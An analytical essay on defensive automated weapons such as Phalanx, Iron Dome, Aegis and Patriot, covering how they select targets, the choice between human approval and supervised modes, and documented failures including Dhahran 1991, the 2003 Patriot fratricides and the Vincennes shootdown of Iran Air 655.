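# Defensive autonomous weapons as precedent: Aegis, Phalanx, Patriot and their failures

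## How defensive weapons select targets and fire

Defensive autonomous weapons are guns and missile systems that can detect an incoming missile, rocket or aircraft, select it as a target and fire on it while a human crew supervises. Warships have carried them since about 1980, and ground forces use them to protect bases, troops and cities. Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun for ships, and C-RAM is its counterpart on land. Iron Dome defends Israeli towns against short-range rockets. Aegis links the radars and missiles of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot is the US Army's air and missile defence system. Some 89 states operate air defence systems, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021).

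Several of these weapons can also be set to require a person's approval for every shot, and crews often run them that way. Whether a weapon acts autonomously therefore depends on both its design and the setting its crew chooses.

### Why the crew needed help

Engineers automated these weapons because people had too little time to respond to incoming missiles. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-supplied missiles that flew low over the water, and Bode and Watts link the development of Phalanx to the alarm that followed. The US Navy tested the gun at sea in 1977, and production began a year later, according to the U.S. Department of Defense fact sheet *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*.

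A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the horizon until late in its flight. A radar antenna at height h₁ has a line of sight to a missile at height h₂ once the missile is within roughly 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, with both heights in metres. For an antenna 15 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, that distance is about 25 km. Dividing the distance by the missile's speed gives the approximate time until it arrives.

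**Time budget: seconds until impact**

| Distance left | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s (about Mach 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km (missile clears the horizon) | 83 | 25 |
| 1.5 km (gun range) | 5 | 1.5 |

The usable time is shorter than 83 seconds because the radar has to observe an object several times before its computer can calculate a reliable course. A person or a computer then has to identify the object, and an interceptor missile needs time to reach it. By the time only a gun can still hit the incoming missile, five seconds remain.

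A saturation attack sends more missiles at once than people could handle one by one, so operators who insisted on approving each shot could fall behind. Attackers now also mix weapon types. CENTCOM (2026), the US military command for the Middle East, reported that on 7 May 2026 Iranian forces launched missiles, drones and small boats at three American destroyers passing through the Strait of Hormuz. None of the ships was hit. Even Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and wrote the critical account *Patriot Wars*, accepts that large missile raids require a high level of automation.

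### The engagement chain

A search radar first sweeps the sky and detects an object by its echo. The computer then uses repeated echoes to build a track, a running record of the object's position, speed, height and assigned identity.

The next step is classification, which must determine what the object is and whose it is. Bode and Watts explain that air defence computers judge threats mainly by trajectory and velocity, and compare them with approved engagement zones that take account of the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. Some systems also use IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. A missing answer is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, since the equipment may be faulty. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 1991 US Navy training manual that gives this warning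 but then tells crews who are short of time to assume that the contact is an enemy.

If several tracks qualify as threats, the computer ranks them. The decision to fire comes next, followed by a last chance to abort. A Patriot operator can still abort a missile in flight, but with a gun, an abort only stops further rounds from being fired.

With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person authorises the shot. With a human on the loop, also known as supervised operation, the weapon fires by itself unless a person stops it, so it will fire if the operator does nothing.

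Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that a supervisor can intervene "in principle" but that in practice there is a delay. The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it and work out what to do. The damage the weapon can do in the meantime depends on how dangerous its task is and how fast it works. Phalanx fires up to 75 rounds a second, so it could fire up to 150 rounds in the two seconds a supervisor might need to spot a mistake.

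Under Scharre's definitions, a human is still in the loop when the machine picks the target and waits for approval. Bode and Watts place that human on the loop, because at machine speed the approval can shrink to a brief veto. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it also points to a weakness in both arrangements, which depend on a person to check the machine. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output or lack of output without checking other evidence, undermines that check.

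### Phalanx and C-RAM

NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* says the system combines search, tracking, threat evaluation and firing in a single deck mounting and does not need the ship's other sensors. Its search radar finds an object and passes it to a separate tracking radar. The computer then classifies the object as a target if it is approaching the ship within a set speed range and on a course that could hit it. This test does not include an identification friend or foe (IFF) check, so a friendly aircraft that meets the criteria can also be classified as a target.

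The Phalanx gun corrects its own aim as it fires, a feature that Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *MK-15 Phalanx CIWS* calls "closed-loop spotting". The radar tracks both the outgoing rounds and the target, the computer measures the gap between them, and the mounting shifts until the rounds meet the target. The system then checks whether it has destroyed the target and stops firing. The current version adds an electro-optic sensor, which the U.S. Navy says lets it engage small fast boats, helicopters and drones.

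All this can happen without an order for the individual shot, but navies can choose to require one. In 2014 a British defence minister, quoted by Bode and Watts, told the House of Lords that Phalanx was among the few systems in which a machine acquires the target, but that a human must still authorise the release of weapons. The same type of gun can therefore have a human in the loop on one ship and on the loop on another.

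Phalanx's best documented recent success shows how late in an attack it works. On 30 January 2024 Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down. CENTCOM (2024) announced the interception without naming the weapon, but a senior defence official confirmed in Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) that it was Phalanx. American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, officials said in CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. This one came within about a mile. Tollast's *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (2024) gives the speed of such missiles as around 1,100 km/h. At that speed, a missile eight miles away is over 40 seconds from impact, and one a mile away is about five. The defence official declined to explain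 why the longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile sooner, and the public accounts do not establish whether anyone on board approved the burst.

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet struck the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf with two Exocet missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun never fired because it was in standby, a setting in which it could not engage by itself, and the crew did not activate it in time. The crew and the setting were at fault, and the gun's target selection played no part. Kahn and colleagues list the attack among the pressures on the crew of USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner the following year.

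On 25 February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of reflective material that produces false radar echoes. A Phalanx on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett, running in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the Missouri. The Phalanx misclassified the chaff as a threat, but the crew had also left the gun free to fire with a friendly ship close by, and its test of speed and heading does not account for what lies behind the target.

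In June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for gunnery practice in the Pacific. The ship's Phalanx engaged the aircraft instead of the target behind it. Both aviators ejected and survived. Investigators traced the accident to an officer who gave the order to fire while the aircraft was still inside the gun's engagement envelope. The primary error was the crew's, because their procedure was meant to make up for the gun's inability to tell the aircraft from the target.

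C-RAM, short for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar, uses the same gun on land. It goes through the same steps against rockets and shells, but its rounds destroy themselves in the air, because bullets that miss over a city would otherwise fall on people rather than into the sea.

Automation shortens C-RAM's reaction time, but the weapon can still miss, run out of time or be hit itself. When drones and rockets attacked the US embassy in Baghdad on 17 March 2026, a Reuters witness saw C-RAM shoot down two drones while a third struck inside the compound (Reuters, 2026). The fact-checking site Misbar (2026) matched footage of an attack on the embassy that month to the C-RAM's position and found damage to its gun and radar dome.

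### Iron Dome

Iron Dome's classification includes a step that Phalanx's lacks. Once a rocket's motor has burned out, the rocket follows a fairly predictable arc. The radar measures the first part of that arc, and the computer uses it to predict where the rocket will land. The computer then compares that point with a map of the places the battery defends. The system plans an interception if the rocket is heading for a town or a base, and holds its fire if the rocket will land in an open field.

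Prediction saves interceptors, which cost far more than the rockets they destroy, and in a saturation attack it removes harmless objects from the target list before anyone has to deal with them. The crew has a small role. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report against fully autonomous weapons that Bode and Watts cite, says that the human operators of Iron Dome and other air defence systems at most accept or override the computer's plan within seconds.

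The filter works only if the computer has correctly identified the object as a rocket. On 25 March 2018, Iron Dome batteries near Gaza launched about twenty interceptors when no rocket was on its way. The Israeli army found that machine-gun fire had triggered the launches and said the system had been too sensitive. The computer misread bullets as rockets, but people decide how sensitive it should be, and they have an obvious reason to err towards high sensitivity, since a missed rocket may kill people and an unnecessary launch wastes only money.

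### Aegis

Aegis covers a much larger space than a single gun, and its crew can specify in far more detail what the system may do. Its radar can follow more than 100 targets at once. The crew instructs the computer through doctrine statements, which are if-then rules for which tracks to flag or engage. According to *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a study by a US Navy commander, these rules can refer to a track's range, bearing, altitude, course, speed, identity and IFF response, and to whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water.

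A hypothetical rule might be to engage any airborne track that is inbound, below 100 metres, faster than 250 metres a second, within 20 kilometres and without a valid IFF reply. Most cruise missiles on their final approach would match this rule, but so would a friendly jet that came in low and fast with a broken transponder. The crew writes the rules before deployment, based on what it knows about threats in the region, and should update them when the ship moves elsewhere. The crew therefore exercises much of the human judgement in an automatic engagement weeks before the system fires, without having seen the aircraft or missile it will fire at.

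Kahn and colleagues set the Aegis settings beside those of Patriot:

| Division of work | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Operators identify each track | Manual | Manual identification |
| The computer identifies tracks | IFF, identification and drop-track doctrine | Automatic identification |
| The computer flags threats and operators fire | Auto SM | Semi-automatic mode |
| The computer fires unless an operator halts it | Auto-Special | Automatic mode |

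The Standard Missile (SM) is the ship's main interceptor. Drop-track doctrine clears false contacts, such as weather, from the screen. In Auto-Special, the most automated setting, the ship fires on tracks that match rules set in advance.

The US Navy normally requires a person to act before Aegis can fire. Montgomery writes that this requirement is built into both the doctrine statements and the hardware, where a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch disables the missile launchers until someone turns it. Operators gave her two reasons for the requirement. They regarded lethal force as the commanding officer's responsibility, and they did not trust the system enough to let it fire alone. They distrusted it partly because they found it hard to foresee how several doctrine statements would interact, and partly because the radar can register objects that do not exist and miss real ones in turbulent air or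 near a coast.

Montgomery thinks this caution is becoming dangerous. She opens with a fictional attack on a destroyer whose Aegis system needs an operator's permission to engage. The ship's interceptors have only begun to climb when Mach 3 missiles hit the hull. Her arithmetic on the timing is sound, and real engagements have come close to this scenario. Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* describes one in which USS Thomas Hudner hit a drone with a missile less than a mile from the ship. A second drone was by then too close for missiles, so the ship's combat system selected the deck gun, which hit the drone a few hundred feet out with its third shot.

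### Patriot

Patriot crews choose between two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks, identifies and ranks threats, but an operator must approve each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley calls the automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" because it gives operators few points where they can influence the computer's reasoning and still leave the rest of the work to it.

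Hawley also offers an explanation for why the two modes fit together so badly. Semi-automatic Patriot was a modest step on from Hawk, the Army's earlier air defence missile. The automatic mode seemed to come from somewhere else, so he asked an engineer at the main contractor, who said the company had adapted the mode's engagement logic from Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic missile system that was briefly operational in the 1970s. This is one engineer's recollection, which Hawley passed on decades later, but it fits the design.

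Safeguard was built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once it was authorized to fire, its computer controlled the engagement, and a mistaken shot was a tolerable risk because nuclear warheads were already on the way. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with airliners and friendly jets, where it is much more likely to confuse one track with another. Hawley's early studies found its engagement rules too brittle for that setting, meaning that they failed in situations their designers had not foreseen. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

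Upgrades from 1988 onwards gave Patriot a limited ability to hit ballistic missiles, but these engagements are too fast and complex for a person to approve step by step. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley recalls that the Army received reports of near misses with friendly aircraft as well as praise, but it concluded that it could trust the automatic mode. It then reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft.

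## Patriot: when the machine misclassified its target

Twelve years before those shootdowns, a Patriot battery guarding the air base in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, made the opposite mistake and never fired at an incoming Iraqi Scud missile. The missile hit a US Army barracks in the city on 25 February 1991 and killed 28 American soldiers.

### Dhahran, 1991

The fault was in how Patriot's computer kept time. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, explains how the system tracks a target. Once the radar has detected something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be when the radar next looks. It sets a window, called the range gate, around that point and then processes only the echoes inside it. An echo there confirms that the object is a Scud. If the window is in the wrong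 place, the system loses track of the missile.

The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted in whole tenths of a second, and the computer had to convert that count for the calculation. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer's registers, designed in the 1970s, held only 24 bits. Skeel notes in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the conversion therefore cut the value slightly short, and that the error grew in proportion to the time on the clock.

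After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million ticks and the computed time was 0.3433 seconds short, an error of about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. GAO's figures for the shift of the window imply that a Scud travels at about 2,000 metres a second, so it would cover roughly 687 metres in 0.3433 seconds.

| Hours since last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
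| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the window had shifted by 50 per cent and Patriot could no longer track a Scud. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its window had shifted about five times as far. Patriot's designers had expected it to move around Europe, operate for a few hours at each site and shoot at aircraft flying at up to Mach 2. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place for days and faced missiles flying at Mach 5.

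The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February its Patriot office in Alabama received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift in the window after eight hours. American commanders had no such data because they had decided against attaching recorders, which they feared might shut the system down. The office released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but did not say how long was too long. Officials presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target. They never used the Israeli data to work out the limit, although a 20 per cent shift in eight hours means a 50 per cent shift in 20. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, crews could have reset the clock by switching the computer off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

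In *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Ding (2024) blames the failure on the distance between the contractor's programmers and the soldiers who used their work. He argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. That seems too strong, since a message telling crews to restart the system every eight hours would have prevented it.

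Human supervision did not help here in either of Patriot's modes, because an operator cannot approve or correct an engagement that the computer never proposes. Even if Patriot had fired, it might not have saved the barracks. The Army's project manager said Patriot had succeeded against 70 per cent of the Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the two main documents behind that figure did not support it.

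### The Tornado, March 2003

In 2003 Patriot's computer reported missiles that did not exist, which led to fratricide, or mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry into the first case.

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March, two Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet. An American Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile killed the second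 Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The computer had classified the jet by its flight profile and its failure to answer the IFF challenge. The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. Ding quotes Scharre's finding that operational tests had already revealed the risk of Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that the Army had neither corrected the problem nor included it in operator training.

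IFF should have prevented the error. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, and a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have ruled out the classification. The aircraft's transponder had passed a check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the flight. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though the codes might not have helped, because a power failure could also have stopped the Tornado's Mode 1 replies.

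The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have revealed a friendly jet with a broken transponder. The board called this "autonomous Patriot battery operation", and in the British summary "autonomous" means that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* repeats the term in its list of causes, where a reader could easily take it to mean that the weapon acted by itself.

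The accounts do not establish which mode the battery was using. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, and Brookings says the crew acted on the computer's recommendation, which would fit semi-automatic mode. But Hawley traces both shootdowns of 2003 to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and his description of the rules after the Tornado's loss implies that batteries were already using it. In either case, the computer misclassified the aircraft and the crew accepted the classification. The Tornado case therefore cannot show that requiring a person's approval would have prevented the shot, because the crew may well have approved it.

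The crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board concluded that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. CENTCOM's investigators stressed the aircraft's transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, and nobody faced discipline. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed those rules among eight contributory factors. It also criticised the planners for setting return routes without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

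### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. Hawley explains that batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, was flying an F/A-18C back from a mission over Iraq. In his last email home he had named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns, UPI (2003) reported. Hawley gives this sequence for what happened near Karbala:

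1. Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile. There was no missile, and investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference.
2. The tactical director, who was coordinating the batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. The director wanted only to prepare for an engagement.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
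4. As the interceptor approached the predicted target, it turned on its own seeker. It found White's jet and hit it.

Because of the safeguard, the familiar order "ready" now amounted to "fire" when the system was in automatic mode and a hostile track was on the screen. The tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

According to Ding, when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a "ghost track", the trajectory of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The Army's history of the war also mentions electronic interference as a possible contributor to the shootdown, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

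According to CENTCOM's summary of its investigation, described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), people gave the order to fire, whereas in Hawley's account they gave an order to prepare and the machine fired. In CENTCOM's version, one battery identified the jet as a missile and notified the command centre, which also designated it as one. Seconds later a second battery reached the same conclusion and decided that it was itself the target. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

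Hawley, who studied the shootdowns for the Army and spoke to its investigators, explains the mechanism, which CENTCOM's summary omits. But he published his account 14 years after the event, and it has not been reconciled with CENTCOM's. Ghost tracks might explain part of CENTCOM's version. If the batteries' radars jointly produced the false track, their agreement resulted from the fault and did not independently confirm the track.

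The accounts also differ over blame. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. CENTCOM's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Ding includes the incident among Patriot's failures and reports that pilots already feared flying near the batteries because the radars locked on to them so often. But the pilot also erred, mistaking the battery for an enemy one.

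### 41,000 flights and nine missiles

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, reviewed all three incidents and identified three shortfalls. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve and money to fix it. Second, air defence units could not reliably share and match their tracks, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's operation was largely automatic and relied on crews who had learned to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

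The panel counted some 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. With numbers like these, even a very accurate system will fire a noticeable share of its shots at friends. Suppose that Patriot wrongly engages one friendly flight in 20,000, so that it is right about 99.995 per cent of them. Then:

wrong engagements = 41,000 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 2

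share of all engagements = 2 ÷ (2 + 9) ≈ 18%

Hawley's tally for the war is the same, with two of 11 engagements directed at friendly aircraft. (Ding puts it at three of 12, because he includes the F-16.) The share depends as much on the number of real missiles as on the error rate:

| Friendly flights wrongly engaged | Enemy missiles engaged | Share of engagements against friends |
|---|---|---|
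| 1 in 20,000 | 9 | about 18% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 9 | about 2% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 900 | about 0.2% |

The automatic mode made sense for the kind of war in the bottom row. A crew that trusts every hostile label during a raid of 900 missiles will almost always be right. In Iraq, the same crew using the same software would be wrong nearly one time in five, and it could not tell from the screen which situation it was in.

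The one-in-20,000 figure is only illustrative. Two shootdowns are too few to establish a rate, and they are also statistically compatible with a true rate of one in 6,000 or one in 170,000. Many flights probably never came within range of a Patriot, while others passed several of the roughly 60 batteries. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots potentially had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so the error rate per observation must have been far lower.

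The panel still judged Patriot's missile defence to be "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The panel counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and no ballistic missile caused any damage or casualties among coalition forces. The panel acknowledged that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight.

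Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's summary of the Army's history, and Patriot engaged nine of them. It shot down none of the cruise missiles. Of the 14 missiles that Patriot did not engage, four were out of range and one exploded after launch. The Army gave no official explanation for the remaining nine, but implied that at least three were not heading for anything worth defending. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a CENTCOM spokeswoman as saying that crews had held their fire against six missiles because of where they were predicted to land.

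The panel was assessing how well Patriot stopped ballistic missiles aimed at defended areas, and for that task its verdict of success is fair. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war, but all three people it killed were in friendly aircraft.

### What changed after 2003

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, acted first. After the F/A-18 was lost, it barred them from firing without specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft but weakened the missile defence. Crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage a FROG-7, one of Iraq's short-range missiles, and Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. He thinks the order effectively removed Patriot from combat and that it was lucky no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote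 in 2017.

The Army's changes were slower and less drastic. Hawley thinks the most important was accepting that the system is not always right. The Army added more oversight to the decisions leading to a launch, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught operators how to question the computer's classification of a track. Ding adds that the military upgraded the software and adjusted the displays. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check after take-off and that the cockpit warning cover every kind of transponder failure.

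Hawley found that much had not changed by 2017. Training was not much longer, and most of the new material had been added to old courses. Soldiers still moved on to other jobs before they became proficient. In operational tests of new Patriot software, crews still made the kinds of errors seen in 2003, especially when a test departed from its script.

Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have helped much, since they had little time and little information on which to overrule the computer. He wants soldiers involved much earlier in the software's design, because by the time they test a nearly finished system it is too late to change its basic structure. The Tornado inquiry partly supports both men. It found that a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, which favours Hawley's emphasis on training, but the crew could not have fixed the broad criteria or the missing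 communications in a minute. For the F/A-18, Ding concedes that developers would have struggled to discover the ghost tracks in advance.

### Recent reports, 2024 to 2026

Evidence of more recent Patriot errors is much weaker. Three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026. CENTCOM blamed Kuwaiti air defences, according to DefenseMirror's *Kuwaiti Air Defense Shoots Down Three U.S. F-15E Jets in "Friendly Fire"* (2026), but AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes later reports that a Kuwaiti fighter may have shot them down. In August 2024, DefenseMirror reported that Ukraine was investigating whether a Patriot had shot down one of its own F-16s.

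The best-documented case is an explosion over Bahrain on 9 March 2026, which injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. CENTCOM said that an Iranian drone had hit the neighbourhood. *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* (Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, 2026) concludes with moderate-to-high confidence that an American-operated Patriot interceptor passed over the neighbourhood at low altitude, and attributes most of the damage to the interceptor's explosion. The main evidence is a video filmed near the battery, which shows an interceptor flying much lower than the smoke trail of an earlier one, followed by a distant flash. The clip ends 19 seconds after the flash without any sound of an explosion. This is consistent with an explosion over the damaged homes, which were 7.4 kilometres away, because sound travels only about 6.5 kilometres in 19 seconds.

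Bahrain then acknowledged that a Patriot had been involved, according to Dawn's *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation. It said the missile had successfully intercepted a drone and denied any malfunction. Neither Bahrain nor the United States produced evidence of a drone, and Reuters could not confirm or rule one out. Lewis and his colleagues thought the interceptor's low path might indicate a fault, but they could not exclude a deliberate shot at a low-flying drone, which they said would have been irresponsible over a residential area. The public evidence indicates that a Patriot exploded over people's homes, but it does not show what the computer had classified as the target, which mode the battery was in or whether a person approved the shot.

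## Aegis and the crew: misread data and misplaced trust

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. Tapes from the ship's Aegis computers recorded the aircraft's height, speed and IFF replies, and many of the crew's button presses. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the tapes with the crew's testimony, which differed from them on several of the most important points.

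### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The Vincennes was already fighting when the airliner took off. Iranian gunboats had fired on its helicopter that morning, and the ship had closed on them and opened fire. Three minutes into the flight, a round jammed in the ship's forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim its other gun, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew runs a battle.

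Bandar Abbas airport served both airliners and military jets. Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter there the week before, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. When the radar detected the Airbus, an operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every track that began in Iran.

The ship's identification supervisor then checked the aircraft's IFF signal. Any aircraft can reply in Mode III, but Mode II is military. The Airbus sent only a Mode III code, but the supervisor's indicator also briefly showed a Mode II reply with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

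That indicator picked up replies only from inside a range gate. The gate did not automatically follow an aircraft selected on the screen, so the operator had to move it by hand. The supervisor selected the Airbus as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The Airbus flew towards the ship while the gate stayed near the airfield, where military aircraft were parked. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a reply from one of those aircraft could have reached the ship. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had attributed another aircraft's reply to the airliner. The main Aegis computer, which matches IFF replies to tracks, never recorded a Mode II reply for the Airbus.

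Word of an F-14 spread over the ship's voice circuits. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the airline schedule and found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the route crossed a time zone and the Airbus was late. One officer jumped up and said the plane might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him.

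The ship broadcast repeated warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the civilian frequency. The warnings were also ambiguous, because they gave a course and speed without making clear which aircraft they were meant for.

Rogers told his superior that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. At 20 miles he waited, because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. The altitudes he heard were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer reading out track data, began to report that the aircraft was descending.

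| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Events on the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 |
| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 | Rogers holds fire |
| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 | Rogers hears that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
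| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits the Airbus |

Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Aegis had not prompted him to, because none of the alert rules in its doctrine statements had been triggered. The weapon had a human in the loop, and its requirements delayed the crew. It would not launch until they had completed a sequence of commands. The officer responsible repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, while another operator asked more than 20 times for a guidance radar that the system would not assign without authorisation.

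Several crew members later remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet. Fogarty found that the Airbus passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea.

Two crew members on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, read the civilian IFF code and judged that the aircraft was a regular commercial flight. They remembered telling their tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it.

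### Why the crew got it wrong

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the coordinator had reported a descent when his console showed a climb. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who expects an attack unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit that expectation. Fogarty also offered a simpler possibility, that the coordinator had read out the shrinking distance and his listeners had mistaken it for altitude.

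Neither explanation accounts for the lack of a second check. Rogers's main adviser on air threats had the correct altitude on his console but did not look at it. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and considered reliable. Rogers had moved this adviser to the seat beside him, which left a less experienced officer in the post that would normally have checked such reports.

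Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended Rogers, arguing that the false F-14 identification and the reports of descent had probably not been decisive. An unidentified aircraft had left a military airfield during a battle, flown straight towards the ship and ignored warnings, and Rogers had minutes to decide. Crowe also blamed Iran for starting the gun battle and letting an airliner fly into it.

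General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, also thought Rogers had made the right decision on the information he had. But Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". His reading fits the timeline better than Crowe's, because almost everything on Crowe's list was already true at 20 miles, when Rogers chose to wait. In the next two minutes the aircraft came closer and the reports of descent began. The shorter distance alone might have persuaded Rogers to fire, but Fogarty thought that a captain who relied only on the Aegis data might not have fired.

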